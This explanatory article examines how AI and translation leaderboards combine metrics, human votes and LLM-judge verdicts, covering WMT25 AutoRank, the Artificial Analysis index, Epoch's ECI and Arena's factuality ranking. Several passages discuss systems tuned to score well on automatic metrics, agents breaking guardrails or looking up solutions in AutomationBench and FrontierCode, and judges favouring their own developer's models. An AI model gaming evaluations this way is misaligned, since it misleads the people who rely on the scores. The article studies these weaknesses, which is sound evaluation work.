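AutoRank put one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in 15 of the 16 language pairs. People gave it the highest score of any machine system in only one, English to Korean. Their overall favourite was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the best machine system or tied for best in 14 pairs. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT did better with AutoRank because of how it was trained. Its developers used reinforcement learning to reward high scores from a larger version of XCOMET and from GEMBA with a different judge, both closely related to metrics in AutoRank. Other systems that used metrics in training, or to choose among several candidate translations,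 also tended to do worse with people than with AutoRank.

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system. People ranked it second for Czech and Russian, and it was the best of the small open systems in ten language pairs. Training on the metrics had raised its automatic score more than it had improved its translations.

### Spread, language and tuning

Kocmi and colleagues' published scores also show how far the rest of the order agreed. The table gives tau between the human order and AutoRank for the ten language pairs that used all or nearly all of these metrics and for which the paper reports agreement between annotators. Each row covers 18 machine systems.

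| Language pair | Human scores, best to worst | Correlation between annotators | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 to 10.5 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| English to Serbian | 94.2 to 41.8 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 92.9 to 80.1 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| English to Italian | 79.4 to 53.4 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| English to Ukrainian | 90.3 to 79.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 to 32.4 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
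| English to Russian | 83.4 to 56.2 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 to 67.8 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| English to Chinese | 88.4 to 70.5 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 to 0.9 | 0.96 | −0.20 |

Leaving Egyptian Arabic aside, AutoRank tended to agree better with people where people agreed better with each other. If two annotators give the same translation very different scores, even a perfect metric can't match both. The spread of quality also matters, because systems that are far apart are easier to order. The Icelandic systems covered 67 points and the Chinese ones 18. But spread doesn't explain everything, since both sets of Ukrainian systems were closer together than the Chinese ones and had a higher tau. WMT's choice of systems for human evaluation probably lowers all these figures, because it left out many systems that both methods would have put near the bottom.

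Of the ten languages, Icelandic had the best agreement even though it has fewer than half a million speakers, so having few speakers did not in itself lead to poor agreement.

Egyptian Arabic is a different kind of failure, because the annotators agreed almost perfectly but AutoRank's order was worse than chance. Annotators scored GPT-4.1 at 77.0 and Shy-hunyuan-MT at 3.2, while AutoRank put Shy-hunyuan-MT first. Several other systems that AutoRank ranked highly also scored below 5 with the annotators. These systems may have written fluent Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, which an annotator would notice at once but a metric might not detect. Kocmi and colleagues knew that some metrics can give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language, and they named the target language in the prompt for the LLM judges, but that was evidently not enough.

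Nobody had established that the newer metrics were reliable for Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, so WMT used only chrF++, a relative of BLEU that counts the short runs of characters and words a translation shares with a reference. Its tau with the human order was 0.68, as good as most of the figures in the table. It put Shy-hunyuan-MT second to last, and people put it last, with a score of 1.7. When a system has trained on newer metrics, an old one it hasn't trained on can be a useful check. chrF++ did badly on Maasai, with a tau of 0.20, but the best machine translation there scored only 9.8 out of 100 and the annotators hardly agreed with each other, so there was little reliable difference between the systems to measure.

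Close competition and noisy annotators mostly make the order of neighbouring systems uncertain. Tuning to the metric is worse for anyone who wants to know which system is best, because it changes which one ranks first. Like the steady bias in the example of models A and B, the error from tuning doesn't shrink as the test set grows.

In 2025 AutoRank also helped decide which systems people would evaluate. According to the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), annotators typically scored 18 systems per language pair, and the automatic rank became the final result for the rest. Annotators might never have scored a good system that the metrics underrated. For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every system except obviously bad outliers, and compare translations with one another.

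One automatic evaluator entered in 2026 shows why the organisers still need those human scores. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that the evaluator gave post-edited human translations an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and translations that people had written from scratch an average of 13.3. The evaluator might be right, since in 2025 annotators put human translations in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. But it might also be biased towards text that resembles machine output, and the organisers can't tell which from its scores alone.

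## Averaging separate results into one index

AutoRank, the translation contest's automatic ranking, merged five scores for each system into one. General leaderboards do the same with results from very different tasks. Their organisers choose a suitable scoring method for each task, convert the results to one scale, weight them by task and add them up. Any of these choices can change which model comes first.

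### A method for each task

*HuGME* (Ligeti-Nagy, Madarász and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate method for each part of a Hungarian-language benchmark. An answer key marks the multiple-choice questions. A spell-checker flags words missing from its dictionary, and GPT-4 then removes the false alarms. GPT-4 also judges whether answers are biased, toxic or off topic. The researchers chose it after trying three judges, and it classified toxicity correctly 81% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-3.5 and 50% for Claude. They left out a test of hallucination (stating false things as fact) because its tool gave inconsistent results and did not match human evaluations. This was sensible, and it has the same effect as giving the test a weight of zero.

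The University of Hong Kong's business school uses all three methods in its rankings. According to its *Evaluation Strategy*, algorithms, LLM judges or human experts assess the answers, depending on the task. The school scores closed questions by accuracy. For some open questions, the judges grade each answer, for example from 1 to 7. For others, they compare two models' answers, which produces Elo ratings.

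Accuracies and Elo ratings have to be put on a common scale before they can be averaged. Even the 1-to-7 grades can be rescaled in more than one way. An average of 5.6 becomes 0.80 if the organisers divide it by 7, but 0.77 if they rescale the grades so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1.

### Putting the results on one scale

Suppose accuracy and human ratings each count for half of an index, and the models have these results:

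| Model | Accuracy (%) | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1400 |
| B | 80 | 1420 |
| C | 70 | 1410 |
| D (added later) | 75 | 1100 |

Min–max scaling gives the best model on each measure 1 and the worst 0, and places the others in proportion between them. Before D joins, A gets 1 for accuracy and 0 for its rating, an average of 0.50. B gets 0.5 and 1, an average of 0.75, and leads. When D joins, the lowest rating falls from 1400 to 1100, while the highest stays at 1420. A's scaled rating rises from 0 to 0.94 and its average to 0.97. A now leads B, which stays at 0.75, even though neither model has changed.

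Three other methods are common. A standard score is a model's distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. Average rank uses only each model's place in the order. Win rate is the share of the other models that a model beats, averaged over the measures.

| Method | A and B before D | A and B after D | Does the leader change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | 0.50 and 0.75 | 0.97 and 0.75 | Yes |
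| Standard scores | 0.00 and 0.61 | 1.01 and 0.41 | Yes |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 2.0 and 1.5 | 2.0 and 1.5 | No |
| Win rate | 0.50 and 0.75 | 0.67 and 0.83 | No |

Like min–max scaling, standard scores fail because one very weak model inflates the spread of the ratings. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Arrow* that average rank and win rate always put the models in the same order, and here both keep B in front. But they ignore the size of a gap. B's 20-point lead in ratings counts for two places, although B would win only about 53% of votes against A, while A's ten-point lead in accuracy counts for one.

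Adding other models can also reverse an ordering by average rank. If two models with accuracies of 84 and 86 and ratings of 1100 are added to A, B and C, B falls to fourth in accuracy, so its average rank worsens from 1.5 to 2.5, while A's stays at 2.

Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in real results. They ranked 15 models on a world history exam by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding a model caused such a reversal in 44 of the 57 subjects of MMLU.

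A fixed scale prevents the problem. Suppose the organisers divide accuracy by 100 and convert a rating R to (R − 500)/2000, regardless of which other models take part. A then gets 0.90 and 0.45, an average of 0.675, and B gets 0.80 and 0.46, an average of 0.63. Adding D changes neither average. However, the chosen range implicitly weights the two measures. Here, ten points of accuracy count as much as 200 rating points. If the scale covered fewer than 200 rating points instead of 2,000, B would lead.

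### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a fixed scale of this kind in its Intelligence Index. In version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released in October, knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up 25% of the total. The company's methodology lists nine parts:

| Category | Part | Weight | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
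| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | LLM judges compare pieces of work and check a rubric |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Programs check the final state of business software |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | An LLM judge checks a rubric |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Tests, and an LLM judge with a rubric |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Tests |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Tests |
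| Science | CritPt (hard subset) | 10% | A grading server checks numbers, formulas and code |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | An LLM compares answers with reference answers |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | An LLM compares answers with reference answers |

Fixed procedures alone determine 40% of the index. A language model does at least some of the grading for the other 60%, though for 25% of the index it only checks whether an answer matches a reference. People wrote the tasks, tests and rubrics, but no part of the index uses votes from a crowd or experts comparing the models' outputs. The index therefore combines two of the three methods, and a high total doesn't mean that people would prefer the model's answers.

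Eight of the parts produce percentages. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which merges pairwise verdicts with rubric results, and Artificial Analysis converts it with the formula

share = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000).

"Clamp" means that a result below 0 becomes 0 and a result above 1 becomes 1. The company sets the rating of GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000, which converts to 0.25. With a 15% weight, this adds 3.75 points to the model's total out of 100. A model rated 1600 gets 0.55, which adds 8.25 points.

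On this scale, a lead of 100 rating points, which means winning 64% of comparisons, adds 0.75 points to the total, the same as a five-point lead on FrontierCode. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) described GPT-6 Astra's gain of about 85 rating points over GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase as substantial. A gap that size would add about 0.6 points to the current index. Astra's 19.2-point lead over Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would add 1.9 points, although Terminal-Bench has a smaller weight than AA-Briefcase. A part's influence on the ranking therefore depends on how widely its scores vary between models as well as on its official weight.

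When Artificial Analysis adds a model to the index, it also freezes the AA-Briefcase rating used in that model's total, so later entrants can't change existing totals. The model's published rating can still change. Raschka, who recalculates the four category scores from the published results, warns that their average can therefore differ from the official total. Two models with equal published ratings today may also have different ratings counted in their totals, because they joined the index at different times.

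The choice of judges deserves more attention than the formula. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna, are the LLM judges for parts worth 45% of the index. GPT-6 Luna did badly in Han and Kim's study, but checking one criterion or comparing an answer with a reference is a much narrower task than choosing the better of two answers. Still, averaging the parts won't cancel out a bias if both judges share it. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis spreads the judging across models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce such bias.

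The index's parts and weights change often. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a science exam, in September because the best models had saturated it. In the version before October's, the categories were agents (30%), coding (20%), general (30%) and scientific reasoning (20%). With version 5, the best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The new tests may have exposed a real difference that the old ones missed. Private questions or answers may also have contributed, since their share of the index rose from 45% in version 4.3 to 60%, and developers can't tune a model to tests they haven't seen. The totals alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

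### Gates and averages

In an average, a strong result can make up for a weak one. AA-Omniscience, for example, contributes 10% of the index for correct answers and 5% for avoiding false ones. A model that declined every question would get nothing for accuracy but still earn the full 5% for avoiding false answers. A gate prevents this by setting the score to zero if a model fails one check.

In AutomationBench-AA, an agent must meet certain conditions on each task to score above 0. The original benchmark, *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), tests agents on office workflows across simulated applications such as an inbox, a calendar and a customer database. A program then checks whether the right data ended up in the right place. Artificial Analysis sorts these checks into objectives, which the agent has to make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true.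 An agent that completes four of five objectives and breaks no guardrail scores 0.8. An agent that completes all five but breaks a guardrail, perhaps by altering a record it should have left alone, scores 0.

Apart from that gate, the agent gets partial credit, which changes the results considerably. Artificial Analysis reported a score of 68.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which completed every objective without breaking a guardrail in only 41.6% of the tasks. The nearest rivals it named were Grok 4.6 (66.7%) and GLM-5.3 (62.2%) by score, but Claude Fable 5.1 (32.1%) and Claude Opus 5 (28.3%) by share of tasks fully completed. The completion rate is more useful to a business that can't use a half-finished workflow, but only the score enters the index.

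FrontierCode 2.0 gives a patch zero if it fails any blocking criterion. *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition's post about the first version, defines these criteria as those that a project's maintainer would treat as hard stops in a review. A patch that passes them all gets a weighted score across the rubric. The blocking criteria address the weakness that METR found in SWE-bench's tests. Artificial Analysis also gives zero to an agent that looked up the solution.

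Gates also magnify grading errors. GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents, gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion, and each task has about 13. If the judge randomly fails 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer will pass all 13 only 77% of the time. With averaging, the same errors would lower its expected score by only two points out of 100. Gates therefore suit checks that rarely fail good work. For a vague criterion such as "professional tone", partial credit is safer.

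Each of these gates applies only within a single task. The index then averages the results, so a high score in one area can again offset a low score in another. An agent that broke a guardrail in every AutomationBench-AA task would lose at most 5 of the index's 100 points, and it could regain them by scoring higher in science.

### What no combined ranking can guarantee

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no way of combining voters' rankings has every property one would want. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three models and three tasks, no method can do all of the following:

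- produce a consistent overall ranking from any set of task rankings
- put A above B whenever every task does
- avoid letting a single task always decide
- make the order of A and B depend only on how each task orders those two.

Average rank and win rate break the last condition. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, three models compete on nine tasks. Models 1 and 2 each win 10 of their 18 comparisons, so they tie for first. A fourth model then joins, which loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but beats model 1 on three. Model 2 now leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16, out of 27 comparisons each, although the order of the original three hasn't changed on any task.

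Comparing two models at a time by majority meets the last condition but can go round in a circle. Gordienko and colleagues give a case from the formal logic questions in MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If shorter times and outputs are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. These results form a cycle, so no ranking is consistent with all three. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

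They also describe conditions that rule out cycles. One is that the models can be ordered along a line, for instance from smallest to largest, so that each measure has one best point and models do worse on it the further they are from that point. Speed might peak at the small end and accuracy at the large end. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked, all 57 subjects met this condition. An organiser can run the same check before choosing a method.

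Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings, so an average of scores on fixed scales can meet all four conditions. However, averaging requires assuming that a given gain on one task is worth a known amount on another. Zhang and Hardt tested how much the overall ranking depends on that assumption. They replaced the correct labels for a share of a task's questions with random ones, which brings the models' scores on that task closer together without favouring any model. They then searched for the combination of these changes across tasks that would alter the overall ranking most.

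The worst mix reversed 54% of model pairs on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which has six very different tasks. It reversed 12% on SuperGLUE, whose eight tasks rank models much more alike. The correlation between how much the tasks disagreed and how far the ranking could move was 0.96 across the benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 across those that use win rates.

The worst case is extreme, because the researchers could spoil nearly all the labels in a task. When they had to leave at least half intact, the figure for the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%. In an average, shrinking every gap between models' scores on a task by 90% has the same effect as cutting the task's weight by 90%. The experiment therefore measures how much a ranking depends on its weights. The weights matter most when the tasks disagree, which is also when combining tests, LLM judges and human votes is most useful,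 because each adds something the others miss.

### Estimating ability instead of setting weights

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids setting weights by hand. It treats each benchmark score as evidence of one underlying ability, much as an IQ test does. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a benchmark in place of an opponent and a slope added. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

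Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the recorded scores. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, and publishes a 90% interval for each of the other models. Two models can be compared without having taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests by taking both. This is useful because most of the possible scores don't exist. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the full table.

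The slope determines how finely a benchmark separates models. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A benchmark that is far too easy or too hard for a model provides little information about its ability, since every model of similar strength would score near 100% or near zero. A saturated benchmark therefore loses its influence on the top of the ranking without anyone having to remove it.

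The choice of benchmarks still affects the result. If Epoch AI added ten more coding benchmarks, the estimated ability would move closer to coding skill. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the index leaves out Elo-style benchmarks such as WebDev Arena because it needs scores between 0 and 1, so a model's popularity with voters doesn't affect its score. Some scores come from developers, who may report only their best results, so Epoch AI adds its own tests and independent leaderboards. Each new result requires refitting everything, which can shift the scores of models that haven't changed.

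The most serious assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say this is not true and that they assumed it for simplicity. Their predictions were fairly good on benchmarks with plenty of data, explaining 71% to 81% of the variation in scores on average. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. A highly specialised model can be the best in its field and still get a low ECI.

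The ECI is better for comparisons over time. In November 2026, Globaia, a science-visualisation group, switched one of its charts to the ECI from the Artificial Analysis index because version 5 of that index had re-scored only the newest models. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability over time on one scale.

### Publishing the parts as well as the total

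Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on the Artificial Analysis index, with category scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A model that scored 26 in all four categories would have the same total but suit quite different buyers. A profile, which gives the score for each category, lets readers see such differences and apply their own weights.

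Models with the same total score can also differ on the individual tests. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on version 4.3, but Fable did better on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a coding test, while Astra did better on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench-AA. Doubling Terminal-Bench's weight to 20%, and reducing the other weights in proportion, would have raised Astra's score by about 0.8 points relative to Fable's. The total also leaves out cost, which was $3.26 per task for Astra and $7.63 for Fable.

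An estimated ability can also be broken down by field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope unchanged and re-estimates a model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI scales every field to rise at the same overall pace, so these scores can't show whether models are improving faster in mathematics than in software engineering.

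One drawback of profiles is that each score is based on fewer questions than the total. The hard subset of CritPt, for example, has only 40 problems. If a model attempts each problem once and solves half of them, its score has a standard error of almost 8 points. Repeated attempts reduce that error but don't add problems to the set. Readers who just want a shortlist may also prefer a single number to nine separate scores.

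A publisher can give both and also report how much the order depends on the weights. If one model leads another in every part, no positive weights will reverse their order. Otherwise, some weights will. With the fixed scales in the example above, B overtakes A only if human ratings carry more than 91% of the weight. Few readers would weight them that heavily, so A's lead is much less sensitive to the weights than its margin of 0.675 to 0.63 suggests.

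## Fitting one ranking to votes, judge verdicts and checks

An index like Artificial Analysis's has to put every result on one scale before averaging. An organiser can avoid that step by turning each result into comparisons between models and fitting one set of Bradley–Terry ratings to all of them. If model A answers a test question correctly and model B doesn't, A wins that comparison, just as it would if a voter or judge preferred its answer.

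### Treating each test question as a voter

Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, pooled questions from two test collections, the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM, with votes from Chatbot Arena. They ranked the models that attempted each question by the measure its original benchmark used, then combined these rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to three or more competitors. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A comes first with probability 4/7 and B then beats C with probability 2/3, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 8/21, or 38%.

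As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the models don't need to have answered the same questions. When Ghosh and colleagues deleted 95% of the measurements, the ranking hardly got worse. Users can also request a ranking based on the questions that match one topic, such as immunology.

To test the method, the researchers compared its rankings with rankings by average score on each of four benchmarks. Tau was 0.99 on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 0.88 on HELM, but 0.80 and 0.64 on two benchmarks for models that also read images. Bradley–Terry ratings of the kind Arena uses matched the average-score rankings slightly less closely on the first two (0.97 and 0.85) and much less closely on the others (0.69 and 0.42). The researchers consider average scores a poor standard and used them only because they had no better one, so a tau of 0.64 could reflect a fault in either the fit or the average. None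 of the four benchmarks included human votes, so the test also provides little evidence of how well the method combines votes with test results.

Like average rank, this method ignores the size of each gap. It also still weights sources by how many questions they supply. Every question counts once, so a source with 50,000 questions has ten times the influence of one with 5,000.

### Arena's factuality ranking

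The leaderboard that Arena launched on 14 July 2026 instead uses a stated weight to combine votes with fact-checking. The fact-checking is meant to catch errors that voters overlook.

Arena draws battles at random and extracts the separate claims from both answers. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. For example, it would check a claim about a president's age, but not a claim that the president is doing a good job. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena calibrates these estimates against claims it has already verified, so that about 80% of the claims rated 0.8 should be true.

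Next, Arena averages the probabilities within each answer and converts the gap between the two averages into a soft outcome, which is a number between 0 and 1 instead of a plain win or loss:

outcome for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(average A − average B)/T))

Suppose A's claims average 0.95 and B's average 0.80. A gets 0.82 of a win if T is 0.1, but only 0.62 if T is 0.3. Arena sets T so that the factual outcomes vary as much as the votes do. The average weights all claims equally, so a wrong release date for a film lowers it as much as a wrong dose of a drug.

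Finally, Arena looks for the one set of ratings that minimises

loss = (1 − w) × vote loss + w × factual loss + a small penalty on extreme ratings.

Each loss measures how badly the ratings predict that kind of outcome, and w is the factual weight, 0.25 by default.

For the launch, Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 battles on its text leaderboard and 40,000 on Search Arena, where models can search the web. Text answers averaged five claims and search answers nearly ten. About 87% of the claims in text answers and 89% of those in search answers were true. These figures don't measure how much searching helps, because Arena sends requests to Search Arena when they probably need the web.

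As the weight on factuality rose, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models gained or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's models lost or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily. OpenAI was the only provider whose flagship models had become steadily more factual as they became more popular. Google's most factual models were still the old Gemini 2.5 series. The leading companies have released newer models since July, so the pattern may have changed.

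Preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation across models, and Arena concludes that they are largely separate qualities. That conclusion is plausible, because a refusal contains no errors but wins few votes, and a long answer can win votes despite several errors. But mistakes in the fact-checking would also weaken the correlation, and Arena's announcement gives no error rate for its search agents.

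### Answers with nothing to check

In about a quarter of text battles, neither answer makes a checkable claim. Arena's rules depend on which answers make claims:

| Which answers make checkable claims | Factual outcome |
|---|---|
| Both | Soft outcome based on the gap |
| Only one, and its claims are true overall | Tie |
| Only one, and its claims are false overall | Loss for the answer that made them |
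| Neither | None, though the vote still counts |

Most claims are true, so an answer that makes no checkable claims will usually tie with one that makes some. A model that never made a checkable claim would therefore score 0.5 or slightly better on factuality, and only the votes could lower its rank.

An answer with one safe claim scores higher than an answer with none. If the opponent's claims have an average rating of 0.85 and T is 0.1, an answer with no claims ties, but an answer with a single obvious claim rated 0.99 gets 0.80 of a win. Training a model to do well on this measure alone would teach it to state only a few obvious facts.

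### Who chooses the weight

Suppose model X wins 60% of votes against model Y but only 45% of factual outcomes. If Arena averages each loss over its own battles, the best-fitting win rate is the weighted average of the two rates. At the default weight, that is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 45%, or 56.25%.

| Factual weight | Fitted win rate for X | X's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 70 |
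| 0.25 | 56.25% | 44 |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 17 |
| 2/3 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 45% | −35 |

Y leads at any weight above two thirds. With many models, one set of ratings has to fit every pair at once, so the fitted rate for X and Y would not be exactly this average.

Averaging each loss separately matters when one kind of evidence is much more plentiful. If an organiser instead added up the losses from 10,000 votes and 1,000 factual outcomes, a nominal factual weight of 25% would be about 3% in effect, and X would keep a 67-point lead.

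According to *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), Arena chose the 25% weight so that models that make many false claims can't rank high but the ranking still reflects what people prefer. It chose this weight without measuring how much users value accuracy. Arena also warns that its fact-checking is "very pedantic". In July 2026, visitors could turn the factual adjustment on or off but couldn't change its weight.

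The data can't determine the right weight, because votes and fact checks measure different qualities. A law firm might want a factual weight of 80%, especially because the models were least factual on legal and government requests. That weight would put Y ahead. Someone looking for party games might want no factual weight. Arena's charts of each model's score at every weight are more useful to both than the default ranking, because they show the weights at which two models change places. Confidence intervals are usually wider at high factual weights, though, because Arena has fewer fact-checked battles than votes.

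### Automatic votes for new models

Arena also fits human and automatic evidence together to rate new models sooner. AutoEval, which Arena introduced on 30 July 2026, replaces the voters with a reward model trained on past votes to score answers. The new model answers real requests that other models have already answered, and Arena converts the difference in reward scores into a soft vote. It then fits these soft votes together with human votes on the other models.

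Arena tested AutoEval on models released after April 2026, when the reward model's training data ended. AutoEval's scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores these models later received from human votes. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval identified the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points.

All the evidence about a new model still comes from the reward model. The human votes help rate its opponents, but they can't correct a bias in the new model's favour until people start voting on it. A model trained to score highly on a similar reward model could gain from this, as Shy-hunyuan-MT did from translation metrics.

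### Turning a rubric into matches

AA-Briefcase, from the Artificial Analysis index, combines two kinds of evidence other than human votes. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks in four business projects. Agents must produce spreadsheets, presentations and other documents from nearly 2,000 source files, some of which contradict each other.

LLM judges first check each submission against a pass-or-fail rubric. They also compare submissions from two models, once on the quality of the analysis and once on presentation. A rubric result isn't a comparison, so a program compares the rubric results of two submissions and records the outcome as a synthetic head-to-head match, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The final rating combines these matches with the verdicts on analysis and presentation.

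The rubric catches work that looks polished but is wrong, and the comparisons give credit for good work that the rubric doesn't cover. But if the submission with the higher rubric score simply wins each match, one that passes eight checks gets the same win over one that passes seven as over one that passes none. Ratings are also relative, so they don't show how good the work is. At launch, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating but passed every check on only 3% of tasks.

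In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, one judge drawn from its panel of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models gives each verdict. In early December 2026, the top six models were all from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with a rating of 1811, and the best model from another company, Meta's Muse Wonder Full, had 1729. If the Anthropic judge raised Claude's win rate by 15 percentage points and the other two judges were neutral, the average would rise by five percentage points. In an otherwise even match, that is worth about 35 rating points, so self-preference of that size wouldn't fully explain the 82-point gap.

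### A quality score for each rater

Version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase changed only how Artificial Analysis fits the ratings. It now uses Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, designed for paid online raters of uneven quality. Each rater has a quality η, the probability of reporting the true preference. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, then

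P(rater chooses A) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p).

When η is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When η is 0.5, the rater is choosing at random, and the choices have no effect on the ratings. When η is close to 0, the rater nearly always picks the worse item, perhaps after misreading the instructions, and the fit counts each choice as a vote for the other item.

Estimating rater quality doesn't require knowing the correct answers in advance. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with η = 1 for every rater and fitting the ratings. They then re-estimate each rater's quality from how well that rater's choices match the ratings, and repeat both steps until the estimates converge.

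Artificial Analysis uses past judgments to estimate rater quality, η, for each kind of check. If A wins 70% of the verdicts on presentation and η is 0.9, the estimated true win rate is 75%, and A's lead grows from 147 points to 191. Using one η for a whole set of verdicts mostly widens the gaps between models, which fits the company's report that the order largely stayed the same. For the rubric, the company treats the synthetic matches as free of rater error because a program decides them. But LLM judges decided which checks each submission passed, and any mistakes they made carry over into the matches.

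Crowd-BT assumes that all raters are judging the same quality, so it would be a bad way to combine Arena's votes with its fact checks. Votes are more plentiful, so the ratings would mostly follow them, and the model would treat the fact checks as coming from a poor rater because they often disagree with the votes. The fit would then discard much of the information that Arena added the fact checks to provide.

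### What weighting the judges gained

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, argue that Crowd-BT suits careless or hostile people better than LLM judges. LLM judges rarely pick the worse answer on purpose, but some are better than others at seeing small differences. The researchers therefore multiply the gap between two models by a sensitivity γ for each judge:

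P(judge chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(a − b)))

If a judge with a sensitivity γ of 1 chooses A 75% of the time, a judge with a γ of 2 chooses A 90% of the time and one with a γ of 0.5 chooses A 63% of the time. The fit estimates the judges' sensitivities and the models' strengths together, without human labels.

On Chatbot Arena data with 20 models and ten LLM judges, this raised the Spearman correlation with the ranking by human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. (Spearman's correlation is another measure of agreement between rankings, and 1 means they are identical.) Xu and colleagues also point out that GPT-4 moved from third place to first, where most people would have put it. But its score was only 0.003 above the runner-up's, with a 95% interval of about 0.21 either way, so the data don't reliably show which model is better.

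In another test, six weak judges outnumbered two strong ones, and weighting raised the correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. This comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the reference came from the same method applied to all the data. The simulations are better evidence because their true scores are known. In them, the 95% intervals from equal weighting contained the true score less than 95% of the time, and extra comparisons lowered that share further by shrinking the intervals around a biased estimate.

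Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, tested a similar method, BT-σ, on a jury of eight small open models. It uses the probability that each judge gives to its verdict, which many commercial models don't reveal. The judges compared 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles, and the researchers measured how well the resulting order matched human ratings:

| Method | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
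|---|---|
| Averaging the judges' probabilities | 0.452 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.484 |
| Bradley–Terry, equal weights | 0.494 |
| BT-σ, estimated weights | 0.505 |
| Best single judge (Gemma 2 9B), Bradley–Terry | 0.504 |

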